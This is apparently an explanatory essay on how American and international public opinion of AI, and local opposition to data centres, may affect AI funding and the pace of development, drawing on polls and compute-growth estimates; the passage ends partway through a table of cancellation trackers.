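# How public approval and disapproval of AI affect the pace of development and the funding of nonprofit and commercial labs

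## What does the public think of AI, and who pays for AI development?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people once thought required a mind, such as answering questions, writing or planning a task. Many recent polls include questions specifically about chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Building such systems requires specialised chips, electricity and scarce staff, which together cost a great deal of money. Public opinion may influence both the people who supply that money and the officials who decide what it may be used to build. In the United States, public opinion of AI now leans unfavourable.

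Predicting whether public dislike of AI will slow development or move funds to more cautious organisations requires understanding how that dislike affects budgets. Voters can express it to legislators, residents to planning boards, customers to companies and donors to charities, but each of these routes can fail. Judging them requires a fair account of what people think and who pays for AI development. Most of the good evidence on opinion is American, so public opinion is less clear elsewhere.

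### American opinion since 2021

Since 2021, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center (2026) has asked adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In its survey of 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 2026, 52% were more concerned, 37% felt both equally, and 9% were more excited. The margin of error was 1.8 percentage points.

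Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that in 2021 the same question found 37% mainly concerned and 18% mainly excited. Concern then rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) links this rise to more capable systems, more public attention and more first-hand experience. ChatGPT also first became available to the public around this time, which suggests that chatbots contributed, but the cause is an inference. The yearly figures since then, 51%, 50% and 52%, show no change beyond sampling error, so Pew's title is accurate for the whole period but a little misleading about the last three years.

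A second series, in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), shows a different pattern. Gallup and Bentley University asked Americans whether AI does more harm than good. The share who said it does fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, when 52% saw equal harm and good and 9% saw more good. Adults as a whole were about as wary of AI in 2026 as in 2023, although the last two years alone would suggest a sharp turn against it.

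Young adults are the exception, and their views do seem to have changed. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, the share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Pew Research Center has also found that excitement about AI has dropped in every age group since 2021. Young adults' views matter to AI companies because young adults use chatbots heavily and are the pool from which the companies hire.

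The most widely circulated figure on the pace of AI development comes from a regular survey that the polling firm YouGov runs for the British magazine The Economist. Of the 1,549 adult citizens polled between May 9 and 11, 2026, 71% said AI was advancing too fast, 27% said the pace was right, and 2% said it was too slow (Economist/YouGov, 2026). Pessimists about AI's long-term effect on society outnumbered optimists by 51% to 25%. Among Democrats, 77% chose "too fast", compared with 68% of Republicans, a smaller gap than one might expect (YouGov, 2026). Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center of the University of Pennsylvania, calls the lack of partisan division on AI "particularly striking" when almost every other issue divides the parties.

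### How wording changes the answer

Other 2026 polls on the pace of AI found lower numbers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported in February that 63% of 5,119 adults thought AI was advancing too quickly. Another YouGov survey (2026), three weeks after the May poll, found 65%. A reader could easily conclude that alarm rose in the spring and then eased.

Differences in the answer options may explain the apparent rise in "too quickly" responses. The February survey let people say they were not sure, and 16% did, while the May question had no such option. Excluding unsure respondents, 75% said "too quickly" in February, compared with 71% in May. In the later poll, about 12% gave none of the three substantive answers, and excluding them brings the "too quickly" share to 74%. With these exclusions, the apparent rise disappears. A January Fox News poll of voters,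 which appears in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found a lower share, with 59% saying too quickly, 33% saying the right pace, and hardly anyone outside those two groups. Its sample and wording differ from those of the other polls, and it is impossible to tell from the totals which difference accounts for the gap.

Small changes in a survey question's verb also matter. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of Americans thought AI was moving faster than they had expected. This would look like disapproval in a headline, but an investor pleased with the pace could have given the same answer.

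The differences are much larger when pollsters ask what should be done about the pace of AI development rather than how people feel about it. The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that campaigns for tighter oversight of AI, advertises on its home page that 82% prefer slowing down AI development and 8% prefer speeding it up. The page doesn't give the poll's date or question. *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, the institute's 2023 press release, gives 72% against 8% for what looks like the same comparison, from a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters in July 2023. Several other figures on the home page match that release exactly, so the 82% is probably three years old as well.

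AI Impacts, a research group that collected the wording of early polls, appears to have the missing question. After reading brief arguments, 82% agreed that "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% that we should speed up. This shows weaker support for slowing down than it seems to, because people who think development is already slow and deliberate enough could also agree, and they had no obvious way to say "carry on as now".

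*Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (2025), a survey co-led by Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found majority support for 17 of 18 possible AI policies. The researchers surveyed 300 working-class adults in California, Illinois and New York in March 2025. Labeling AI-generated content had the most support, at 91%, and slowing the overall pace of AI development had the least, at 38%. The sample is small and comes from three states, two of them among the most Democratic in the country, so the 38% is not an estimate of national opinion. Even a random sample of 300 would have a margin of error of five or six points. The ranking is more useful because the same people judged all 18 policies.

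The table lists the main versions in order. It takes the wording of the three AI Policy Institute items, and the Public First poll, from AI Impacts. The question that gave people a reason for each side comes from Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up*.

| What people had to judge | Pollster | For slowing | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go "slowly and deliberately", or speed up, after brief arguments | AI Policy Institute | 82% | 8% speed up |
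| Slow down development and deployment, or do both more quickly | AI Policy Institute | 72% | 12% more quickly |
| Whether stopping or significantly slowing AI progress would be good | AI Policy Institute | 62% | 26% disagree |
| Speed up for better lives and richer economies, or slow down for safety | Verasight, January 2024 | 47% | 24% speed up, 29% neither |
| Proposals to slow the overall pace, within a list of 18 policies | *Public Perspectives on AI Governance*, March 2025 | 38% | Lowest support on the list |
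| Accelerate, slow, or continue around the same pace | Public First | 33% | 39% same pace, 11% accelerate |

These polls also differ in date and sample, so the 49-point spread cannot all be attributed to wording. Still, the two lowest figures come from the question that offered the current pace as an answer and the one that listed slowing down among other policies. This is consistent with a public that feels AI is moving too fast but has not settled on a remedy. It is also consistent with an earlier study by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank, in which Americans wanted both U.S. progress in AI and rules on safety and data security.

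Few people want AI development to speed up, whichever version of the question they are asked. Support for speeding up never exceeds 24% in the table, and in the 2026 polls on pace, 1% to 6% say AI is moving too slowly.

### Other countries

People outside the United States are often more positive about AI. *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearly compilation from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that 59% of respondents worldwide saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products in 2025, up from 55% a year before. The share who felt nervous also rose, to 52%, so evidently many respondents felt both ways. China and Indonesia rank among the most optimistic countries, and Japan among the least. In India, excitement rose by 2 points between 2024 and 2025 while nervousness rose by 14, the steepest increase in any country in the comparison.

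Only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with a global average of 54%. That is the lowest share of any country in the Stanford HAI data. A country's public can strongly support regulation while having little trust in the regulators.

General questions about optimism are a poor guide to what people would choose when two good things conflict. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure such choices in a December 2025 experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed for innovation or safety, whether government or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international.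 Because of this randomization, the difference between how often people picked proposals with and without a given feature measures how much that feature itself attracted them.

Respondents favored safety over innovation by 12 percentage points, or roughly 56% to 44%. That gap was about four times as large as the gap on either of the other two points. It was widest in Britain, Germany and the United States and smaller in India. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but the gap was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.072, above the usual threshold of 0.05). They were enthusiastic about AI and among those who agreed most strongly that it needs regulation, but they were less willing than Germans or Americans to trade innovation for safety. Answers about public policy from an authoritarian state call for some caution.

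China and the United States matter most for the pace of development because they are the two dominant AI powers, according to Lundgren and Tallberg. A backlash in only one of them would leave the other free to continue. They were also the only two countries in the study whose respondents did not favour international rules over national ones.

### Attitude, salience and behaviour

All the figures so far measure *attitude*, meaning which side people take when asked. The term "public opinion" is often also used for *salience*, which is how much an issue matters to people when they vote, buy or give, and for *behaviour*, which is what they do. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that what people think about AI differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they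 act. The review also examined a database of about 1,800 survey questions and found that the vast majority concern beliefs and judgements. Most of the research is therefore about attitudes, which don't affect funding unless people act on them.

A poll question about AI alone can show how strongly people feel about it, but not its salience, which is how much it matters to them compared with other issues. In May 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that 77% of registered voters in a Fox News poll called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. The same voters might say as much about rents, hospitals and the border, and then choose a candidate based on grocery prices. To measure salience, a pollster has to ask people to weigh issues against each other, or look at how they vote. Even the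 AI Policy Institute, which had good reason to emphasize the issue, acknowledged in 2023 that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics". Evidence from elections is needed to judge whether that still holds in 2026.

Americans are using AI more even as their opinion of it worsens. In the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 (on a slightly different question), and 24% used them every day. In the same survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, so at least 12% of adults must both hold that view and use chatbots, and the real overlap is surely larger. In a February 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 63% had used AI and 58% had little or no trust in it, so at least 21% had used AI despite distrusting it.

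People can find AI useful and still dislike its effect on others. In a survey by Gottfried and colleagues, three in ten adults said chatbots help their own productivity, and only 5% said chatbots hurt it. Yet 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected it to be good. They were less negative about AI's effect on themselves, with 31% expecting it to be negative and 23% positive. Adults under 30 stand out for their use of AI, but they are also the group most likely to expect harm to society, at 48%.

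People do not always choose to use AI. Sixty percent of adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, and 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work, where a manager may have made the decision. A company can earn money from people who want it to slow down.

### Who pays

Investors, customers, governments and donors pay for AI development. Each group has its own reasons, and most members of the public belong to only one or two of them.

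A company's *cost of capital* is the return that investors demand before they will buy its shares or lend to it. If they think that hostile laws or angry customers threaten their profits, they will demand a higher return, and some projects will no longer be worth building. Investors decide based on expected return, so someone who dislikes AI may fund it anyway, and someone who admires it may stay out because the price is too high.

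Customers, both individuals and businesses that build AI into their own products, pay subscriptions or fees for use. Purchasing managers at these businesses care about public opinion mainly when it threatens their companies' sales. Governments are also customers when they buy AI services under contract, and they give research grants, sometimes as access to *compute*, the processing power used to train and run models. Donors are individuals and philanthropic foundations that give without any claim on future profits.

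An organisation's legal form largely determines which of these it relies on. A *commercial lab* is a company that develops AI models with money from investors and customers. Young companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on investors while their sales grew. Google and Meta can also draw on profits from older businesses, mainly advertising, so people who avoid chatbots but use Google Search or Instagram also help pay for AI.

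Some commercial labs, including Anthropic, are *public benefit corporations*, which are for-profit companies whose charters let or require directors to weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. This gives directors legal room to turn down a profitable but harmful course, but the company still depends on investors and customers for money.

A *nonprofit lab* develops or studies AI models and has no owners to pay. It is funded by donations, grants or an endowment, which is a fund whose investment income covers running costs. One example is the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up. Nonprofits may charge for services, but they must keep any surplus inside the organisation, so they cannot raise money by offering investors a share of future profits. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 but now runs its business through a for-profit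 public benefit corporation, in which its nonprofit foundation holds a stake.

A *safety-focused organisation* is one whose stated main aim is to reduce harm from advanced AI. It can be a research nonprofit such as the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group such as the AI Policy Institute, or a company such as Anthropic, which describes itself as an AI safety and research company. The definition includes the word "stated" because many people doubt that a company racing to build powerful models can have safety as its main aim. For funding, legal form matters more than mission. A research nonprofit that wants to grow has to persuade foundations and grant committees that its work is worth doing, while Anthropic has to persuade investors that it will make money.

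## How could public opinion change the pace of AI development?

Public opinion changes the pace of AI development only when someone who controls land, labour or money acts on it, as when a planning board refuses a site, an engineer turns down a job, or an investor demands a higher return. People who expect this to slow AI development disagree about how strong the public's feelings need to be. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks moral disgust could cut off almost everything developers need. Others think ordinary dislike can slow it somewhat.

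### From dislike to stigma

In May 2023 Miller argued that a public backlash could make artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, much less likely to arrive by 2043. He took no position on whether that would be good. The arrival date depends on how hard the technical problems are and how many resources go into solving them. Miller says many forecasters concentrate on the difficulty and assume that resources will keep growing. He thinks that assumption is weak because resources come from people, and people withdraw from things they consider evil.

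He argues that dislike of AI becomes stigma when a vivid harm confirms an old fear. Generations of stories have already taught people to fear dangerous machines. He thinks job losses, sexual uses of AI and violence are the harms most likely to confirm that fear. Job losses matter most for organising a movement, because the first people to lose work may be lawyers, journalists and programmers, who are well educated and politically active and would have free time. Stigma then spreads to the people who fund or supply AI developers.

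Miller expects stigma to affect AI labs' staff first. AI researchers are used to high status and can find well-paid work in games or cybersecurity, so he thinks many would leave if their friends and family disapproved. He also expects investors who already avoid tobacco and weapons to start avoiding AI. If a large company owned a stigmatised lab, its share price would fall as some shareholders sold and others followed them, until the company closed or sold the lab. Banks, law firms and cloud providers would drop AI customers to protect their reputations.

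Laws come last in this sequence, because governments find it easier to ban what people already think is wrong. Miller cites the examples of chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s. Stigma would also help with enforcement, since colleagues and neighbours would report anyone who broke the rules. He says global regulation of AI is probably impossible without stigma.

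Each step is plausible if the public is hostile enough, but Miller has extreme hostility in mind. He compares the future standing of an AI researcher with that of a sex offender or an arms dealer. The 2026 polls show nothing like this. About half of American adults use chatbots, and telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast is much less hostile than disowning a relative who works at OpenAI.

The backlash might also come too late. Miller expects job losses to mount as AI approaches AGI, so the backlash would be strongest when the least development was left to stop. With a 2043 deadline for AGI, a movement had twenty years to form, and it would have less time if AGI came sooner. The public's demands might be too narrow as well. People outraged by sexual deepfakes may demand a ban on deepfakes, which would not affect the training of the most powerful models.

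*Artificial Debates*, an essay on the politics of AI, predicts that an opportunistic political force will notice anti-AI feeling and build a professional movement that demands a ban. It doubts that a backlash would arise from citizens' concerns alone. Such a movement would ease Miller's timing problem, since a party can organise faster than a moral norm can spread. But a movement that belongs to one party gives the other party a reason to defend AI, and Miller's stigma has to be close to universal to work.

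### Three mechanisms that work with ordinary dislike

*Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, a post on LessWrong (a web forum popular with people who work on AI safety), makes the more modest argument that public opinion rarely achieves much alone but encourages people who already have leverage to use it. The post describes three mechanisms.

The post calls the first a *cultural permission structure*. Journalists notice that the public resents an industry and write critical stories because readers will buy them. The stories deepen the resentment, which makes harsher stories acceptable, and eventually someone with power feels safe enough to act. The post's main example is the American press's campaign against monopolies around 1900, which helped President Theodore Roosevelt break them up. In an AI company, the person with power might be an employee with documents to leak, who is more likely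 to leak them if the public will be grateful. The post also mentions Daniel Ellsberg and Edward Snowden, who leaked American government secrets. They are less convincing examples, because both took enormous personal risks and the post gives no evidence that the public mood was decisive for either of them.

The second mechanism is *corporate lip-service*. Companies that fear a backlash say in public that they share people's concerns. Activists, investors and regulators can then quote those statements back at them, and managers find it uncomfortable to keep saying one thing while doing another. ExxonMobil, for instance, published climate risk reports in 2018 after sustained pressure from investors. One objection is that such statements calm the public and let a company carry on as before. The post's author accepts that this is a valid concern, but answers that the alternative to BP's "Beyond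 Petroleum" branding was no change at all. That may be true, but nobody can observe what BP would have done without the branding. Even if the mechanism works, it may affect safety more than speed, because a lab that has promised more testing can do the testing and still build models just as quickly.

The third mechanism, *legislative and regulatory friction*, has the clearest link to pace. It rests on the idea that public opinion is better at stopping things than at starting them. The post credits public opposition with saving the Affordable Care Act during Donald Trump's first term and with stopping the Keystone XL oil pipeline. For AI, it cites the facial recognition bans in San Francisco and Boston and local resistance to data centres in Northern Virginia.

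Friction can have an effect even when a bill fails. Companies learn that a council member, state senator or attorney general with a shaky seat might run as the anti-AI candidate, and that any accident would make this more likely. The post predicts that they will respond by spending more on safety, or at least on public relations. Friction could also cause delays. The public may be able to block an electricity substation even if it cannot get Congress to pass a safety law, and a developer that expects a fight has to allow extra months for permits. That expectation also raises the cost of capital for later projects.

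All three mechanisms depend on how much AI matters to the public, which the post identifies as the bottleneck. When Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, fewer than 0.5% gave an answer in the category that includes AI. The author proposes talking more about job losses and surveillance, but this could backfire if, for example, companies learn to advertise safety they don't practise.

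Some people who want AI to advance also believe that messages to the public can slow it down. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to organisations that survey the public to learn which messages turn people against AI. This shared belief is only weak evidence that such messages work, because campaigners and their opponents both have reasons to treat persuasion as powerful.

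### How approval could speed development up

Public opinion can also speed up AI development. People who like a product use it and pay for it. Labs spend this revenue, and the investment that a growing customer base attracts, on more compute. That helps them train better models, which bring in more users.

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, shows how quickly AI companies can expand when the public takes up their products. After ChatGPT's launch in 2022, chatbots gained hundreds of millions of users, and in 2023 the chipmaker Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company has since agreed to pay its competitor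 xAI up to $15 billion a year for data centre capacity.

But none of these customers had to approve of AI in general, and Anthropic's sales rose sharply while American opinion of AI was getting worse. Demand grew fastest for coding and for tasks that AI agents carry out, and employers will pay for these uses if they save money. Revenue seems to track how useful AI is much more closely than how much people like it.

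Permits and recruitment probably depend more on approval. A town that expects jobs and tax revenue has a reason to welcome a data centre, and graduates are more willing to join a field that their friends admire. The people making these decisions aren't buying the product, so a good product isn't enough to persuade them. *AI populism's warning shots*, a newsletter essay, describes opponents who regard AI as a project that billionaires are forcing on everyone else, and who don't much care whether ChatGPT is useful to them. These opponents could vote against a company's plans at a planning meeting even if their employers are its customers.

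### Would development carry on anyway?

Many industries do well despite public dislike. Finance is the usual example, since people resent banks but still keep their money in them. If AI companies are in the same position, bad polls will be unpleasant for their executives but have little other effect.

The comparison with banking suggests that the AI industry could survive public hostility, but it is a poorer guide to the pace of development. A bank can prosper with the customers and buildings it already has, while AI developers have to multiply their computing power every year to stay on trend. According to Epoch AI, spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year and uses up most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies that lead the construction. The industry must therefore keep asking for new money and new sites, and each request gives someone a chance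 to refuse. AI could become as permanent as banking and still grow more slowly than it would have with public support.

A second objection is that blocked work moves elsewhere. Another county will take a data centre that one refuses, and another investor will buy shares that one avoids on principle. This is often true, but moving takes time. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the construction time of a gigawatt-scale data centre at about two years. A developer that has to start again elsewhere may lose much of that time, although one with several sites already under way may lose almost none.

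A lab that fails to build enough computing capacity can also rent it. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used only 10% to 15%, so they could still get much more by outbidding other users. Renting protects the leading labs by shifting the loss to others, such as smaller AI companies. It also gets more expensive as supply tightens, and rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

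Leading labs that are refused a data center site may not be able to rent compute elsewhere for long. In an illustration by Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. By then there would be little left for them to rent, so a refused site would slow them directly.

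The effect of disapproval on funding and staffing is harder to judge. Miller answers the displacement objection by arguing that stigma attaches to the activity, so people can't escape it by moving to another firm. For this to work on investors, nearly all of them would have to be deterred, because a dollar from someone who doesn't mind the stigma buys as many chips as any other. Top researchers are harder to replace than investors, so his argument is more promising for recruitment.

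The third objection is that rivalry with China overrides everything else. If American officials believe that slowing down means falling behind China, they may push development forward whatever voters think, and China could in fact take the lead if they didn't.

China could not quickly replace lost American capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China had 15%. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's total, but the researchers think the shares are broadly representative. Starting from those shares, China would need about 21 months to catch up if its capacity grew 2.5-fold a year and American capacity did not grow at all. More recent evidence also suggests a wide gap. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, China,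 has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

With a lead of that size, a delay of a few months in the United States would not necessarily put China ahead. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because Chinese developers do well with fewer resources, and Epoch AI describes open models like those of the Chinese company DeepSeek as not too far behind the leaders in quality. More importantly, officials act on how close they believe the race is, so even a comfortable lead may not reassure them.

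Miller answers that stigma in both countries would make an agreement between them possible, but there is little sign of such stigma in China. In a 2024 Ipsos poll that a reader cites in the discussion under *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, 80% of Chinese respondents said AI products excited them, compared with 34% of Americans. For now, the rivalry objection looks strong against hopes of a national or international halt. It is weaker against the idea that local opposition could slow development, because county boards aren't responsible for America's position in the world. That would change if Washington took the decision away from them.

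### How much delay would a loss of compute cause?

Suppose that opposition does take some computing capacity away. A simple model, offered only as an illustration, gives a sense of how much time that would cost. Let a developer's capacity grow by a factor of g each year, and let opposition remove a share c of it once. The developer keeps 1 − c of what it had, so it must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − c) to get back to where it was. If this takes T years, then g^T = 1/(1 − c), and therefore:

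T = ln(1/(1 − c)) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The faster capacity grows, the sooner growth makes up for the loss.

The right value of g depends on what one measures. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Their power needs grew more slowly, doubling each year, because chips became more efficient.

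| One-off loss of capacity | Delay at g = 5 | Delay at g = 2.5 | Delay at g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 days | 42 days | 55 days |
| 25% | 65 days | 115 days | 151 days |
| 50% | 157 days | 276 days | 365 days |

When residents block a data centre, the developer loses a building with a power supply, so the slower growth rates are probably the better guide to the delay. More recent data would shorten the estimated delay a little. Epoch AI reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, or about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, a 10% loss would mean a delay of 46 days. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at one site doubles every seven months, which would mean a delay of 32 days.

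The share c refers to all of a developer's capacity, and planned projects are only part of that. At g = 2, half of the capacity a developer has at the end of a year was added during that year. Cancelling 10% of the year's projects would therefore cut its capacity by 5% and delay the developer by 27 days. Headlines about the number of cancelled data centres can make the delay sound longer than it is.

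A lasting drop in the growth rate of compute causes a much longer delay than a one-off loss of 10%. At 5-fold annual growth, a developer needs two years to increase its compute 25-fold. At 3-fold growth it needs about 2.9 years, or 11 months longer. To cause the same delay at once, opponents would have to destroy about 78% of the developer's capacity. The delay from slower growth also increases over time. A 625-fold increase would take four years at the faster rate and nearly six at the slower one, whereas a one-off loss of 10% causes a 24-day delay whatever the target.

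Temporary restrictions fall in between. If annual growth dropped from 5-fold to 3-fold for one year and then recovered, capacity would end up 40% below its old path, and the developer would be just under four months behind. So a persistent change, such as a higher cost of capital or a permanent shortage of recruits, should slow AI more than a single dramatic cancellation. Cancellations matter most if they recur every year, because they then lower the growth rate.

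Slower growth in compute matters only if it also slows growth in what AI can do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models that link using the *time horizon*, which is the length of task an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon.

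Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with models of different sizes trained using the same methods. As expected, the time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They do not consider this decisive because it covers only two families.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. In this forecast, systems that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute keeps to its old trend. The delay for 80% reliability is seven years. The slowdown in compute comes from OpenAI's budget, not public opinion, but the model would give the same result if hostile voters or nervous investors had caused it. The dates are less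 reliable, because they extend a trend from 2019 to 2025 in which the time horizon doubled every seven months. Faster progress would bring both dates forward and narrow the gap between them.

The simple delay formula assumes that a developer returns to its old growth rate after a loss, but the developer might rent capacity or build faster to catch up. The formula also assumes that growth would otherwise have stayed constant. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects their length to reach its economic limit around 2027. Growth could slow after that for reasons unrelated to public opinion, and the slowdown could easily be credited to protesters by mistake.

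Better algorithms are the largest omission from this estimate. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate that these improvements are worth a 3.5-fold increase in compute each year. If they continued at that rate regardless of hardware, slowing compute growth from 5-fold to 3-fold a year would delay the capabilities due in two years by about five months rather than 11. But Whitfill and colleagues assume that developers need compute for the experiments that produce new algorithms. In that case, slower hardware growth would also slow algorithmic progress, and the delay would again be 11 months. Their assumption rules out AI systems doing enough of the research to keep improving without much more hardware. If that happened, blocking data centres would delay progress much less.

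## Has opposition to data centres slowed the growth of computing power?

Local opposition is stopping more American data centres every year, but there is no clear sign yet that it has slowed the overall growth of computing power. It may be too early to tell. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so most of the large projects that communities turned away in 2026 would not have added capacity until 2028.

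### Why local planning gives opponents so much power

A data centre needs land with the right zoning, a connection to the electricity grid and, usually, a lot of water for cooling. If it burns gas to make its own power, it also needs an air pollution permit. Different officials decide on each of these, so opponents may need to persuade only one of them to block a project.

Many of these decisions are also discretionary, so officials can refuse without giving much of a reason. Kerwin Olson, who runs an environmental campaign group in Indiana, told Fortune (2025) that technology companies were asking planning commissions and drainage boards for tax abatements, zoning variances and special exceptions. He described the result as "a $3 billion box that creates maybe 30 jobs". Whatever the exact numbers, a county that turns down a data centre gives up some tax revenue and a few jobs, but its residents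 can still use ChatGPT.

Developers sometimes press ahead with a data centre after local people reject it. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and Fortune (2026) reports that construction began weeks later. In Pennsylvania, developers are still pursuing a project that was rejected. One resident says the developers offered households $10,000 each for their support, according to UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed*.

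### How many people oppose a data centre near them?

Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,000 adults by phone in March and asked whether they would favour or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". It found 71% opposed, including 48% strongly opposed, and 27% in favour. Only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area when asked in the same words.

Two months later, a poll by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI labs, found that 38% of respondents would support a data centre near their home and 34% would oppose it, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

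The gap exists partly because more than a quarter of Milltown's respondents took neither side, compared with 3% of Gallup's. That doesn't fully explain it, because among people who took a side, 53% supported a nearby data centre in Milltown's poll and only 28% in Gallup's. In a third poll, which Public First ran in August for the technology think tank ITIF, more than a quarter of people also took neither side, but 46% were opposed and 26% in favour, according to ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026). Data centres had the least support of the ten kinds of local development in that poll.

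The order of the questions probably raised Gallup's figure. The survey was about the environment, and interviewers first asked people how much they worried about the environmental impact of AI data centres. Timing explains less of the difference between polls, because the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 49% opposed, 22 points below Gallup, in a survey that also ended in March.

It is therefore hard to say what share of Americans would oppose a nearby data centre, but the share has almost certainly grown. Embold Research polled registered voters four times in a year, with the same question, for Heatmap Pro, which sells data on local opposition to energy projects and data centres. In August 2025, 43% supported a data centre near them and 42% opposed it. Opposition reached 51% by February and 75% in August 2026, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose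 a data center near their home* (2026). Annenberg found that opposition rose from 49% to 61% between March and the early summer. The two pollsters use different methods, but both found opposition growing by three or four points a month.

### Is this opposition to AI?

The opposition to data centres in these polls may reflect worry about electricity bills as well as dislike of AI. Axios describes data centres as a stand-in for wider anger about AI, partly because so few opponents live near one. Only 8% of the opponents in Milltown's poll knew of a data centre near their home, according to Particle.news' *Half of Voters Support a Temporary Moratorium on New Data‑Center Construction*. But people don't have to live near a data centre to worry that it will raise their bills, and 67% of voters in the same poll mentioned higher energy bills as a concern.

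When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, half mentioned the resources that data centres use, such as water and electricity. Others mentioned traffic, pollution or the cost of living. Concerns about AI itself accounted for most of the rest (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Annenberg's survey also suggests that views of AI are not the main cause of the rise in opposition. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, while the share of Americans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%.

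The recent rise in opposition is probably mostly about data centres rather than AI, so a more popular AI industry might still struggle to get permits. Developers might have more success getting them by paying for their own power lines and using less water.

Many people also object to where a data centre is built more than to the data centre itself. America Is All In (2026), a coalition that campaigns for climate action, found that support for building data centres in the United States exceeded opposition by nine points, but that Americans opposed them in their own communities. If most opponents feel this way, a developer refused in one county has reason to try another.

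### How many projects has opposition stopped?

Heatmap Pro counted six data centre projects cancelled after local opposition in 2024 and 25 in 2025. The projects cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Developers or officials cancelled more than 20 others in the first three months of 2026.

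Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the largest estimate of the value of cancelled projects. It reports more than $260 billion in cancellations from January to September, about half of it from July to September. It also finds that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled.

Other trackers use different definitions. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that Relae, a climate services company, counted 16 projects stopped by community opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. *Q1 2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) has much higher counts because it also includes projects that opposition only delayed. *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter.

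| Tracker | What it counts | Period | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | Cancellations | 2025 | 25 | Less than $130 billion |
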